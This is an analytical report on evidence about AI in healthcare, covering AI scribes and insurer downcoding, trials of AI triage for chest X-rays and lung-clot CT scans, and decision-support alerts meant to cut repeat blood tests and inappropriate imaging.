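Pearson says insurers can pay the higher bills, pay for an expensive visit as if it were a cheaper one (known as downcoding), or cut their rates for everyone. Many have chosen downcoding. In October 2025, according to Dai and colleagues, Cigna began automatically reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. Aetna Better Health has carried out similar reviews.

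Advisory Board, whose parent company Optum belongs to the same group as a large insurer, reports that downcoding costs a practice about $50 per visit on average. At that rate, 61 downcoded visits a year, only about 4% of the year's total, would offset the $3,044 that a UCSF physician gained. Holmgren and colleagues found no increase in denied claims, but their data end in April 2025, before Cigna's policy began. Insurers also still pay part of a downcoded claim, so the loss could be absent from counts of fully denied claims.

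Hospitals object to downcoding. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claims about AI and coding unsubstantiated and says insurers often cut payments without reading the medical notes. It attributes the more intensive coding to an ageing population, more chronic disease and changes in the coding rules. Its evidence includes a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in an index of how sick hospital patients are. But that index covers patients who stay in hospital, so it doesn't show that patients at outpatient clinics, where most scribes are used, have become sicker.

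The association also accuses insurers themselves of inflating diagnoses. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to cover older people and pays more for sicker members. An insurer can therefore benefit when doctors record more diagnoses, even while it resists paying those doctors for higher-level visits. The association cites a congressional advisory commission's estimate that such coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

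TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* describes an insurer analysis of maternity care in which many patients had a particular diagnosis on their bills but never received a transfusion or other appropriate treatment for it. The mismatch suggests that some codes did not reflect the care patients received, and it contributed to about $22 million in extra spending in 2023 and 2024. However, a claim doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the note behind it. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of insurers, says in ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* that its members will track inflated coding and set expectations for hospitals that use AI.

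Dai and colleagues expect insurers to cut their basic rates as well when contracts come up for renewal. Clinics that adopted a scribe early would have had a few years of higher income by then, while those that never bought one would be paid less for every visit even though their coding had not changed. Small practices and clinics that serve poorer patients are the most likely to be without a scribe, because many can't afford the software or the staff to set it up.

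## Trials and hospital records on imaging AI and waiting times

AI can shorten the wait for a radiology report, but there is much less evidence that patients then get a diagnosis or treatment sooner. In LungIMPACT, a large randomised trial, AI prioritisation cut the median reporting time by 13 hours without significantly changing the time to diagnosis. An earlier, much smaller trial without AI halved the time to diagnosis. In that trial, staff read X-rays while patients were still at the hospital and could offer a CT the same day.

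### Faster reports in LungIMPACT

Woznitza and colleagues analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that five English NHS trusts took at GPs' request between July 2023 and December 2024. The qXR software checked every X-ray, and the people writing the reports could see its marks. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted staff to suspected abnormal X-rays so that they could report those first. Because the software was in use on all days, the trial tested only the effect of changing the reading order.

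| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT, all patients who had one | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |
| **Number of CTs** | | |
| On the same day as the X-ray | 84 | 88 |
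| Within 72 hours | 236 | 241 |

The difference in reporting time was statistically significant, but the differences in other waiting times and in cancer stage at diagnosis were not.

The median of 53 days to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes every later CT, even one done months afterwards for an unrelated illness. CTs within 14 days are a better guide. The researchers checked records by hand and found that the X-ray had never triggered a CT more than 14 days later.

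Of the 2,766 CTs done within 14 days, only about 6% took place on the same day and 17% within England's 72-hour limit. Prioritisation made almost no difference to either figure.

### What 13 hours could change

If the whole 13-hour saving had reached patients, they would have had their diagnosis about half a day sooner, or about 1% of a 46-day wait. The trial could not have detected such a small change, because Woznitza and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of ten days. The confidence interval for the time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, which is about eight days less to seven days more on a 46-day wait. Even for CTs within 14 days, the interval includes a saving of 13 hours.

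LungIMPACT is therefore good evidence that faster reports did not lead to a much larger time saving later in the pathway. It can't show whether patients moved through the pathway 13 hours sooner or lost that time waiting for the next step.

Fixed appointments could also make a gain harder to detect. Suppose a hospital's specialists discuss new cases once a week. If reports come 13 hours sooner, about one patient in 13 can be discussed a week earlier, if that meeting has room, and the rest see no change. The average wait would then fall by about 13 hours, but the median may not change.

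The 13-hour figure may also overstate the benefit. X-rays often waited two days for a report, so those from different days probably shared a queue. If prioritisation was on for Tuesday but not Monday, a flagged X-ray from Tuesday could overtake one from Monday. The Monday patient would then wait longer because of the AI, widening the gap between the two groups.

qXR also flagged many X-rays, which limited the gain. It marked an opacity, a pale patch with many possible causes, on at least 19,000 X-rays, or about a fifth of the total. The more X-rays staff have to move to the front of a queue, the less each one's wait shortens.

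On prioritisation days, 1,452 of 42,833 patients (3.4%) had a CT within 14 days, compared with 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) on other days. Woznitza and colleagues don't discuss this difference. By a simple significance test, chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand trials. But the number of CTs was not one of the trial's planned outcomes, and searching through many results will often turn up an unlikely one by chance. Slightly more patients also had a CT at any later time after prioritisation days (15.6% against 15.1%). The alerts may therefore have led to extra CTs instead of bringing forward those that patients would have had anyway.

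### Delays after the report and missed cancers

In UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, says "the bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". The later steps he lists are telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the specialists' meeting. The small number of quick CTs supports his claim, but the trial can't show which of these steps held patients up.

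Interviews suggest that the reasons differed between hospitals. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, interviewed staff at the five sites before and after the software arrived. One site had 13 radiographers who could report X-rays and already offered same-day CTs to patients with abnormal X-rays, so it had little to gain. A radiologist at another site said it lacked the capacity for same-day CTs and implied that they would delay other patients' scans, asking, "if we're doing those now, what are we not doing?"

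Some of the longest delays followed X-rays that seemed normal. Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 38 days when both the software and the radiology report flagged an abnormality. It was 106 days for the 53 patients whose X-rays only the software flagged, and 177 days for the 33 whose X-rays both classed as normal. Detecting the cancer on the first X-ray could save far more than 13 hours.

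Following the software might not have saved those 53 patients 68 days. The comparison counts any mark by the software, even one in a different place from the tumour, and the staff who wrote the reports could see the marks. Cancers that are hard to see may also take longer to diagnose for other reasons.

Following up every mark would also create a lot of work. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed, and found something to act on in 4,994 (19%). The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 6,750 (24%), but this seems to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

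Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't use AI to reorder the queue of X-rays requested by GPs. This conclusion applies to settings like the English NHS, where most reports already arrive within a few days.

### Reading the X-ray before the patient leaves

Some of the same researchers had previously run a trial called radioX. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) reports on 8,682 X-rays that GPs requested at Homerton University Hospital in London in 2017 and 2018. The researchers randomly assigned half-day sessions to immediate reporting, with the offer of a same-day CT, or to standard reporting within 24 hours.

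The standard routine was already fast, with a median reporting time of one hour, compared with zero for immediate reporting. Yet the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days with the standard routine.

| | LungIMPACT | radioX |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Five NHS trusts | One hospital |
| Lung cancers | 558 | 49 |
| What changed | AI flagged X-rays for earlier reporting | Radiographers reported at once and the hospital offered a same-day CT |
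| Median reporting time | 34 hours instead of 47 | Under an hour instead of about one |
| Median time to diagnosis | 44 days instead of 46 (not significant) | 32 days instead of 63 |

One hour can't account for a 31-day gain, so if the gain is real, most of it must have another cause. radioX changed the workflow. The patient was still in the building when the radiographer saw the problem, the radiographer could request a CT without waiting for a GP or a radiologist, and the hospital had agreed to provide the CT that day.

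### How far the two trials support each other

Together, the two results suggest that the steps after the report matter more for waiting times than how fast the report is produced. But this conclusion comes from comparing two separate trials, and radioX is the weaker one.

Only 27 patients in the immediate group and 22 in the standard group had lung cancer, so a few unusual cases can move the median by weeks. The slowest quarter of patients waited at least 70 days with immediate reporting and 78 days with standard reporting, a much smaller gap than between the medians. The researchers had expected immediate reporting to shorten the median wait by 11 days and found a reduction almost three times as large. Small trials that reach statistical significance often overestimate an effect, so the true reduction may be smaller.

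The researchers also changed the main outcome. They had planned to measure the time to treatment or discharge but reported the time to diagnosis, which they say is easier to define. A nearby hospital without immediate reporting had the same median as the standard group, 63 days, which suggests the standard group was not unusually slow. However, that hospital had only 11 cancers.

Fast CTs may not fully explain the gain. If they did, patients with an urgent referral who turned out not to have cancer should also have left the pathway sooner, but their median time to discharge was 30 days with immediate reporting and 27 without, not a significant difference. Perhaps these patients still had to wait for a clinic appointment after a reassuring CT, but the radioX results don't show whether they did.

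The trials also took place under different conditions. Patients in LungIMPACT's comparison group waited a median of 46 days, so there was less time to save than in radioX. LungIMPACT's hospitals could review an X-ray immediately on any day of the trial, with or without prioritisation. If some did so often, waits would have been shorter in both groups and the difference between them smaller.

Permission to act at once seems to have made little difference. In radioX, 15 of the 49 patients with cancer (31%) had a CT on the same day as the X-ray. In LungIMPACT, even among patients with cancer whose X-rays both the software and the radiologist classed as abnormal, only about a quarter had a CT within four days. Acting at once also requires someone to read the image immediately and a CT slot to be available.

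The trial can't show which part of the radioX routine mattered most, because the immediate report and the offer of a CT were provided together. It also didn't measure whether same-day CTs delayed other patients' scans, as the radiologist in the LungIMPACT interviews feared. A hospital that copied the routine would need to track waiting times for all its CT patients.

Woznitza and colleagues also discuss two evaluations of hospitals that introduced AI and a new pathway together. In one, by Storey and colleagues, the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6. In the other, a Scottish evaluation where staff and a pathway navigator were also added, the mean time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, and each X-ray cost £3.59 more. Both results fit the idea that changing the next step matters, but neither evaluation shows how much of the reduction was due to AI rather than the other changes.

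### Many studies report savings, but the pooled results are unclear

In *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, Wenderott, Krups and colleagues at University Hospital Bonn (2024) reviewed 48 studies of AI in routine care. The studies covered X-rays, CTs, colonoscopies and other imaging. Of the 33 that measured time, 22 reported that tasks got faster with AI, but the difference was statistically significant in only 13. Eight found no saving. In the remaining three, clinicians used the AI after a normal reading, so the design added time.

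The team then combined the results of studies that were similar enough to compare. None of the three pooled analyses found a significant effect.

| What the studies timed | Studies | Pooled difference in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a CT | 4 | −0.60 (−2.02 to +0.82) |
| Colonoscopy | 5 | −0.04 (−0.76 to +0.67) |
| Report on a CT flagged for bleeding in the brain | 3 | +0.03 (−0.50 to +0.56) |

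A negative number means less time with AI. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much times vary from case to case. The intervals include both large savings and large losses of time, so the average effect across these studies is very uncertain, and the pooled results are not evidence that AI has no effect.

An average may not mean much here anyway. The three studies of bleeding in the brain all used the same company's software, but reports on positive scans came 11 minutes sooner with AI in one study and 3 and 13 minutes later in the others. Wenderott and colleagues classify the software in the study with the 13-minute delay as a second reader, which checked scans after the radiologist had read them. Software used this way can't be expected to speed up reports in the same way as an alert before the reading.

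The quality of the studies is a bigger problem. The reviewers judged only one of the 45 non-randomised studies to have a low risk of bias and rated 40 as having a serious or critical risk. All three randomised studies had a high risk. More than half of the 48 had a declared actual or potential conflict of interest, and 17 of the studies that measured time didn't explain how. Hospitals with disappointing results may also be less likely to publish them.

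More recent reviews have not resolved the question. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* reports that efficiency improved in 22 of 31 studies, stayed the same in seven and got worse in two, which is close to the Bonn count. Counting favourable studies gives small, biased studies as much weight as large, careful ones. Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, compare AI with human readers but don't pool the results.

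Results may differ so much because moving a scan to the front of the queue saves a lot of time only if the queue is long. In one study in the Bonn review, Ginat measured how long scans showing bleeding in the brain waited before a radiologist read them. After the hospital introduced AI prioritisation, the mean wait for outpatients fell from more than 11 hours to 70 minutes. For emergency patients, whose scans already had priority in practice, it fell only from 85 minutes to 72, which was not statistically significant.

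### AI triage for clots in the lungs

In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration and the University of Chicago, tested this explanation with hospital records and a simulation. They studied CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill quickly. The hospital had introduced Aidoc software that moves scans with a suspected clot to the front of the queue.

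One study compared 4,694 scans from before the AI software arrived with 6,558 from afterwards. During weekday working hours, the mean time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell from 69 minutes to 47. At night, at weekends and on holidays, it went from 45 minutes to 42, a difference that could easily be chance.

Much of the time saved during working hours came from shortening the longest waits. The median wait fell from 35 minutes to 22, while the wait that only 2.5% of patients exceeded fell from about seven hours to just over three. For a dangerous condition, preventing a seven-hour wait may matter more than saving every patient a few minutes.

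These results have several weaknesses. The researchers dropped almost a third of the scans because the recorded report time was earlier than the recorded end of the scan. Staff entered the end time by hand, so some of the remaining times are probably wrong too. The records run from January 2018 to April 2022, so the COVID-19 pandemic covered most of the period with AI and none of the period without it. The software seemed to save about 19 minutes more during working hours than at other times, but that difference is uncertain, with a margin of error of roughly 21 minutes in either direction.

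### How one more radiologist removes the gain

The simulation shows why staffing might matter so much. In each run, 100,000 simulated patients have scans at random times, and a fixed number of radiologists read them. The AI flags 90.6% of the scans with clots and a few of the others, and the radiologists read flagged scans first. The program then compares the waiting times of patients with clots when the AI is used and when it isn't.

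Thompson and colleagues took the other inputs from the hospital's records. They included all scans read by the radiologists who handled possible clots, because a scan for a suspected clot also waits behind other patients' X-rays and CTs. In working hours, a new scan arrived every 2.17 minutes on average. Scans with clots took about 12 minutes to read and the rest about 6. With that workload, three radiologists would be busy 95% of the time. Outside working hours, a scan arrived every 3.19 minutes on average, and three radiologists would be busy only 64% of the time.

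| Setting | Radiologists | Share of time busy | Predicted saving for patients with clots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 3 | 95% | 30 minutes |
| Working hours, one more radiologist | 4 | 71% | Close to zero |
| Other times | 3 | 64% | 2 minutes |
| Other times, one fewer radiologist and slightly fewer scans | 2 | Just under 97% | Nearly an hour |

Adding one radiologist during working hours almost eliminates the benefit of the AI, while removing one at other times makes the same software very useful. Queueing theory predicts this pattern.

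With these inputs, the standard formula for a queue with several radiologists gives an average wait of about 36 minutes with three radiologists and about 2 minutes with four. A fourth radiologist would therefore shorten the average wait for all patients by about as much as the AI shortens it for the few with clots. The AI may still be the better choice if the hospital can't find or afford another radiologist.

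The time saved also depends on how many scans the AI flags. Making the software more sensitive at first raises the average time saved for patients with clots, because it catches more clots. As false alarms increase, these patients wait behind more flagged patients who don't have clots, and the saving falls. If the AI flagged every scan, the order would be the same as without it. False alarms were not a serious problem in this hospital because the software examined only one type of scan, and scans showing clots made up about 0.3% of the queue. LungIMPACT's software flagged a much larger share of the X-rays.

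The predicted savings of 30 and 2 minutes are close to the observed 22 and 3, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers didn't know how many radiologists were working at any moment. The hospital usually had three or four available for these scans. The prediction fits the working-hours result if there were three, but with four it would be close to zero and wouldn't fit. The comparison also assumes three radiologists at all hours, including nights. A stronger test would use each day's staffing to predict the savings before anyone looked at the results.

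The explanation does fit other studies that Thompson and colleagues cite. In emergency and hospital care, where reports on suspected clots usually come within an hour or two, AI triage saved between 7 and 12 minutes on average, and only one of three studies found a significant effect. Topff and colleagues looked at clots found on scans done for other reasons, which can wait days to be read. The median time to a report fell from more than five days to about two and a half hours, but another study of such clots found no significant change.

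Thompson and colleagues measured how long the report took, not how long patients waited for treatment. Most of their patients were already in hospital or in the emergency department, so a doctor could have given a blood thinner soon after the report. A patient whose GP requested an X-ray has usually gone home by then and needs another appointment. A faster report is therefore more likely to lead to earlier treatment for the patient with a clot, although this study doesn't show that it did.

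### Newer studies and what they time

Some newer studies use measures of turnaround that are a poor guide to how long patients wait. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) asked eight radiologists at a hospital in Singapore to report 1,054 chest X-rays twice. The radiologists first worked without AI, in order of arrival. Four weeks later, they read the same X-rays in an order chosen by AI, which also drafted the reports. The mean turnaround time fell by 91%, from 876 minutes to 82.

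In this study, turnaround time began when the radiologist started a reporting session, not when the patient had the X-ray. The average without AI was almost 15 hours, longer than a normal working day. The radiologists worked through a live list the first time and a saved set the second time, so the first turnaround times may have included time spent waiting for new X-rays or doing other work. If they had read without pausing in both sessions, mean turnaround should have fallen by about as much as mean reading time, which fell by 77%. Sridharan and colleagues warn that their measure is not the same as a patient's wait.

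The reading times are more informative. The median fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays. The radiologists removed at least one of the AI's suggestions in 47% of cases, so they were not simply accepting its drafts. But they had seen the X-rays before, and the study didn't check whether the faster reports were as accurate. Sridharan and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in emergency patients in which AI help with chest X-rays did not significantly change efficiency.

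Time to treatment is a better test, and the clearest gains come when an alert goes straight to the people who act next. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a stroke study in which the team heard about a blocked artery 22 minutes sooner and began the procedure 23 minutes sooner, so the earlier alert seems to have led to earlier treatment. Some breast clinics similarly offer women same-day follow-up when AI flags their mammograms.

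The next large result for lung cancer should come from RADICAL, the stepped-wedge trial in Glasgow. University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* reports that nine hospitals evaluated 87,000 chest X-rays, and says four of the trial's six papers are still being written. Staff interviewed by Steel and colleagues said that patients with suspicious X-rays now had a CT within a few days, and that staff found fewer urgent cases in the backlog. One of the two patients with lung cancer in the focus groups described having a CT after three or four days and treatment within three weeks. These accounts are encouraging, but staff are more likely to remember striking cases, and two patients' experiences can't show what happened to other patients.

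Even RADICAL's main result may leave the question open. According to Veeva's *radiograph accelerated detection and identification of cancer in the lung*, the main outcome is the time until someone decides whether to recommend a CT, which comes before the wait for the scan. RADICAL could therefore show a clear improvement on this measure and still agree with LungIMPACT, in which reports also came sooner. The times to the CT itself and to treatment will be more useful for comparing the trials.

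A smaller trial registered on Syfrah, comparing chest X-ray reporting with and without AI, is designed to follow patients further. One of its main outcomes is the time from a patient's arrival in the radiology department to discharge from hospital, which includes the wait for the X-ray and everything doctors do after the report.

The British government is also adding scanning capacity. The Department of Health and Social Care's *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (2026) attributes a million extra scans a year to 125 more NHS scanners and AI technology together, so the total doesn't show how much the AI contributed. Hospital records could help separate the two. If CT appointments are the bottleneck, patients should be diagnosed sooner at hospitals that gained a CT scanner and the staff to run it, even if those hospitals don't use AI to reorder X-rays.

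## Trials and ordering data on duplicated and unnecessary tests

In randomised trials, alerts that appear as a clinician orders a test have reduced some repeat blood tests, but alerts about scans have had little or no effect. Only one of these trials tested a model trained on patient data, and the largest reduction came from a simple rule.

### Three kinds of unnecessary test

Doctors order unnecessary tests for different reasons, so a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another.

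| Kind of test | Example | Common cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | A second CT of the same injury after a transfer | The doctor can't see the first result or doesn't notice it | Show the earlier result |
| Repeat unlikely to tell anything new | A daily blood count when the patient's counts are steady | Habit and standing orders | Predict the result, or limit the standing order |
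| Inappropriate from the start | A head CT for an ordinary headache | Uncertainty about the diagnosis, or a guideline the doctor doesn't know | Check the request against guidelines |

Under a standing order, staff repeat a test on a schedule until someone cancels the order. For example, a doctor who admits a patient may order a blood count for every morning. She may already know that yesterday's result was normal, so showing it to her again may not prevent an unnecessary test.

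Some tests are both duplicated and unnecessary. HbA1c, for example, reflects a patient's average blood sugar over about three months, so repeating it the next day is uninformative. *Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests* reports hundreds of repeats within 24 hours for tests such as HbA1c, and tens of thousands for phosphorus and blood counts. A hospital study cited in *A Machine Learning-Based Guide for Repeated Laboratory Testing in Pediatric Emergency Departments* found that 20% to 30% of laboratory tests were repeats within 24 hours. The figures from both studies probably include many justified repeats.

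### How SmartAlert works

SmartAlert, developed at Stanford, targets the complete blood count, which measures red cells, white cells and platelets. Its developers trained a model on seven years of the hospital's inpatient records to estimate the probability that a patient's next count will stay within a set range. They interviewed 20 clinicians to agree on how much change still counts as stable.

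Every six hours, the software sends the patient's latest data to the model and stores the prediction in the EHR. If a clinician then orders daily or more frequent blood counts, and the model predicts a stable result, an alert interrupts the order. The clinician can drop the order or dismiss the alert and give a reason.

*SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised pilot across 9,270 admissions in eight units at two hospitals, from August 2024 to March 2025. Patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts in the 52 hours after an alert, compared with 1.82 in the control group, a 15% reduction. That is roughly one fewer blood count for every three or four alerts.

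The 15% applies only to tests that followed an alert, not to all the hospitals' blood counts. In the first three months of an earlier, wider rollout, about 7% of the patients the software screened met the conditions for an alert. If alerts were equally rare in the pilot, showing them for every eligible patient would save about one blood count per 50 admissions.

### How often clinicians followed it, and whether it was safe

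In early results from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2025), 47% of patients had another blood count within 28 hours when doctors saw the alert, compared with 66% when the software logged the alert without showing it. The alert therefore reduced repeat testing by an estimated 19 percentage points. That estimate is uncertain by about nine points either way because only 146 patients were in the group whose doctors saw the alert.

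The early reduction was 29% over 28 hours, almost twice the pilot's 15% over 52 hours. The difference may be because some clinicians postponed the test instead of dropping it, or because the two results cover different patients. When clinicians dismissed the alert, they most often said the test was medically necessary. Others mentioned an upcoming procedure or a drug that affects blood counts.

AMIA also reports that 87% of the model's "stable" predictions were correct, but the model's other accuracy figures imply that about 84% of all the counts were stable, so predicting "stable" every time would have been right almost as often. The model had rated more than half of the counts that did change as stable. A change outside the agreed range isn't necessarily dangerous, and clinicians could overrule the alert, but these figures suggest that their judgement was an important safeguard.

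Liang and colleagues report no adverse effect on the pilot's secondary safety outcomes. This is reassuring about common harms but less so about rare ones. If about 7% of the pilot's admissions met the conditions for an alert, that is only about 650 patients across both groups, and a missed bleed in one patient in a thousand would probably not show up among them.

*Clinical decision support improves the appropriateness of laboratory test ordering* (Delvaux, Piessens and colleagues, 2020) reports a primary care trial of different software, in which doctors ordered tests more appropriately without making more diagnostic errors. This offers some reassurance, but hospital patients are sicker and can deteriorate within hours.

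Liang and colleagues describe several problems that had little to do with the software's accuracy. Clinicians had to decide what a probability meant for a particular patient, such as whether a 10% chance of a changed result justified another needle stick. The developers had to agree with clinicians on which mistakes were acceptable, get a complex model through the hospital's approval process, and design an alert that people could understand quickly. They also had to fit the project to the hospital's priorities, and they found users' comments valuable.

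### What simple rules achieve

Hospitals can discourage repeat tests without machine learning. Saxena, Yang and colleagues describe a fixed-rule alert for blood counts at four New York University hospitals in *A Campus-Wide Best Practice Advisory to Reduce Potentially Unnecessary CBCS*. The alert appears when two counts within 72 hours look stable, for example because haemoglobin is at least 8 g/dL and has changed by no more than 1 g/dL.

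The New York alert appeared 193,000 times in two and a half years, and in nearly 37,000 cases (19%) the clinician did not order the count. This figure is a share of alerts, although Saxena and colleagues call it a 20% reduction in orders. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of those clinicians would have changed their minds anyway. Clinicians who overrode the alert often typed "trend" or "monitor", which suggests they wanted to keep watching a result even when it was steady.

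The strongest evidence for a rule comes from UCLA. Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*, tested an alert for HbA1c orders within 30 days of the last test. The EHR randomly assigned 333 inpatients to the alert or no alert when a clinician began such an order. Clinicians signed 18 orders for the 172 patients in the alert group (10%) and 104 for the 161 patients in the group without it (65%).

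Clinicians at UCLA abandoned about 35% of orders even when no alert appeared. A hospital that counted every unsigned order as a success would have credited the alert with stopping 90% of the tests, although the difference between orders with and without the alert was 55 percentage points.

Hospitals can also change the order itself. *Leveraging the Electronic Medical Record to Assist With Laboratory Stewardship* describes four hospitals that limited laboratory orders based on an average stay of about four days. Median weekly tests fell from 14,323 to 13,476, or 6%. When a standing order expires, a clinician has to request the next test, which is a small change in workflow. The evaluation compared 19 weeks before the change with only eight weeks after it, so other causes could have contributed.

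Clinicians sometimes bypass such controls. CAP TODAY, a magazine for pathologists, reports that inpatient magnesium tests fell by about 18% after one hospital introduced decision support, and remained at the lower level in January 2026. One-off orders and orders entered by laboratory staff rose slightly. The pathologist in charge suspected that some doctors had cancelled the test by mistake, then phoned the laboratory to add it back.

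None of these studies compared a rule with a learned model on the same patients. A useful trial would randomly assign patients to no alert, a fixed rule like New York's, or SmartAlert's model. If the rule prevented as many tests as the model without missing more changes, the hospital could do without the model.

### A trial of advice on imaging requests

*Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System for Imaging Requests* (Barkhausen, Dijk and colleagues, 2025) tested ESR iGuide in 26 departments at three German university hospitals. iGuide applies published guidelines and expert ratings and did not learn from patient data, so the trial is evidence about computerised advice, not machine learning.

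Doctors in all the departments first had to choose the reason for each scan from a list. The researchers then randomly chose 13 departments whose doctors would also see whether iGuide rated the request appropriate, appropriate under certain conditions, or inappropriate. iGuide suggested alternatives, and the doctor could change the request or proceed with the original.

| Share of scored requests rated inappropriate | Before | After |
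|---|---|---|
| Departments with advice | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Departments without advice | 6.3% | 5.2% |

The share fell by about the same amount in both groups. In the main difference-in-differences analysis, it fell by 1.3 percentage points less in departments with the advice, not a significant difference (99% confidence interval from a 2.0-point reduction to a 1.8-point increase). A 15% cut like SmartAlert's would have been only 1.1 points here, so the trial makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a 15% cut.

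The trial scored 65,764 requests, but Kroencke, Dijk and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and insights from implementing clinical decision support systems for radiologic imaging* that iGuide gave no rating for 48% of nearly 129,000 valid requests. iGuide's list of reasons for imaging left out common ones, such as follow-up after an operation, and it initially had no ratings for staging or monitoring cancer. Doctors also found the drop-down menus cumbersome.

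Installing the system took 26 months instead of the planned two, partly because of the pandemic. A fourth hospital let doctors type the reason for a request in their own words, and iGuide could score only about 16% of that hospital's requests. The researchers removed the system there and dropped the hospital from the trial.

According to Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support fails to reduce inappropriate imaging requests*, few doctors changed a request that the decision support system iGuide rated inappropriate, and a few switched to a less appropriate test. The number of requests, radiation exposure and costs did not change noticeably. The researchers had expected about 20% of requests to be inappropriate at the start but found only 7%. After the trial, every department chose to stop using the system.

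### Why the blood-test alerts did better

One possible explanation is that doctors rarely ordered inappropriate scans to begin with, so they had little room to improve. By contrast, most of the blood counts that SmartAlert's model assessed turned out stable, which suggests there were more unnecessary tests to cut. Morton reports in *CDSS fails to reduce inappropriate imaging orders* that the researchers think results might differ where more requests are inappropriate.

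Missing ratings probably mattered too, but an earlier trial suggests they are not the whole explanation. Doyle, Abraham and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging*, randomly assigned 3,511 clinicians at a Wisconsin health system to receive guideline-based alerts or not. Less than a quarter of expensive scans there lacked a rating, about half the German share. Yet the alerts reduced the scans they targeted by only 6%, from about 17 per clinician per year to 16, and the total number of expensive scans did not change significantly.

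Even that 6% may include cases where only the recorded reason for the scan changed. If a doctor changes the reason for a head CT from "headache" to "thunderclap headache", a sudden and severe kind, the scan's rating rises from 3 to 9 out of 9 and the alert disappears, but the patient still has the CT. Doyle and colleagues also mention before-and-after studies in which similar systems seemed to cut inappropriate scans by 50% to 80%, which is a good reason to distrust studies without a control group.

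The type of decision seems to matter more. UCLA's alert shows a clinician the date and value of the result she is about to request, which is often enough to decide whether to order the test. But a doctor ordering a first scan has a question about the patient that a general rating doesn't answer, and may know things about the patient that the menu has no option for.

The alerts also had different defaults. If a clinician did nothing, UCLA's alert removed the order and the Wisconsin alert kept it. A trial that randomly assigned clinicians to one default or the other, using the same alert, would show how much the default matters.

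UCLA's simple rule had a much larger effect than SmartAlert, so machine learning doesn't explain the difference in results. The comparison is rough, because hardly anyone needs a second HbA1c within a month, while many inpatients do need another blood count. Learned models are more likely to be useful for tests like blood counts, where the date of the last test isn't enough to tell whether a repeat would be useful.

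### Epic's 5.8 million prevented scans

Epic, a large US supplier of EHRs, has published a much bigger figure. Bartelt, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *More Than 5.8 Million Potential Duplicative Imaging Orders Prevented in One Year*, counted 32.4 million notices that a patient already had a similar scan or order. After 5.8 million of these notices, clinicians removed the order or left the ordering screen without placing it.

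Epic's count of 5.8 million "potentially prevented" cases is a vendor's tally with no control group. If a clinician left the screen to answer a phone call and ordered the scan ten minutes later, Epic would still count the scan as "potentially prevented". The 5.8 million cases are about 18% of the notices, a smaller share than the 35% of HbA1c orders that UCLA's clinicians abandoned without any alert. Doctors may abandon fewer orders for scans than for blood tests, so the UCLA share may not apply. Still, Epic's count alone can't rule out that the notices had no effect.

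The estimated savings are even less certain, ranging from $310 million if every scan was a cheap one, such as a chest X-ray, to $2.6 billion if half were expensive chest MRIs.

### Shared records and duplicate tests

Only 0.8% of the notices in Epic's figures, or nearly 246,000, came from scans done at other organisations. If clinicians dropped 18% of those orders too, they would avoid about 44,000 scans a year, in a network that had grown to more than 3,000 hospitals by late 2024. The monthly share rose from 0.4% to 1.1% over the year as more hospitals turned the feature on.

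Other studies of shared records differ on whether sharing prevents duplicate tests. Health Data Management's *HIE Cuts Redundant Imaging by 25 Percent* reports that doctors in western New York who used an exchange to see other providers' records were 25% less likely to repeat a scan within 90 days. But *Health Information Exchange*, a 2023 review, describes a study by Adler-Milstein and colleagues in which taking part in an exchange was not associated with fewer repeat scans.

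One possible reason is that the New York study compared doctors who looked up records with doctors who didn't. A doctor who checks for an old scan is probably already trying to avoid a new one. The other study measured the effect of joining an exchange, and a hospital can join without its doctors looking up any records. The effect of joining is the better guide for a hospital deciding whether to pay for access.

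Faster access to outside records may also reduce CT use. *The Effects of Health Information Technology on Quality of Care* includes a study of 2,163 emergency patients in which each hour of faster access was associated with a 2.5% lower likelihood of a CT scan. The study was observational, and records may arrive faster for simpler cases, which may need fewer scans anyway.

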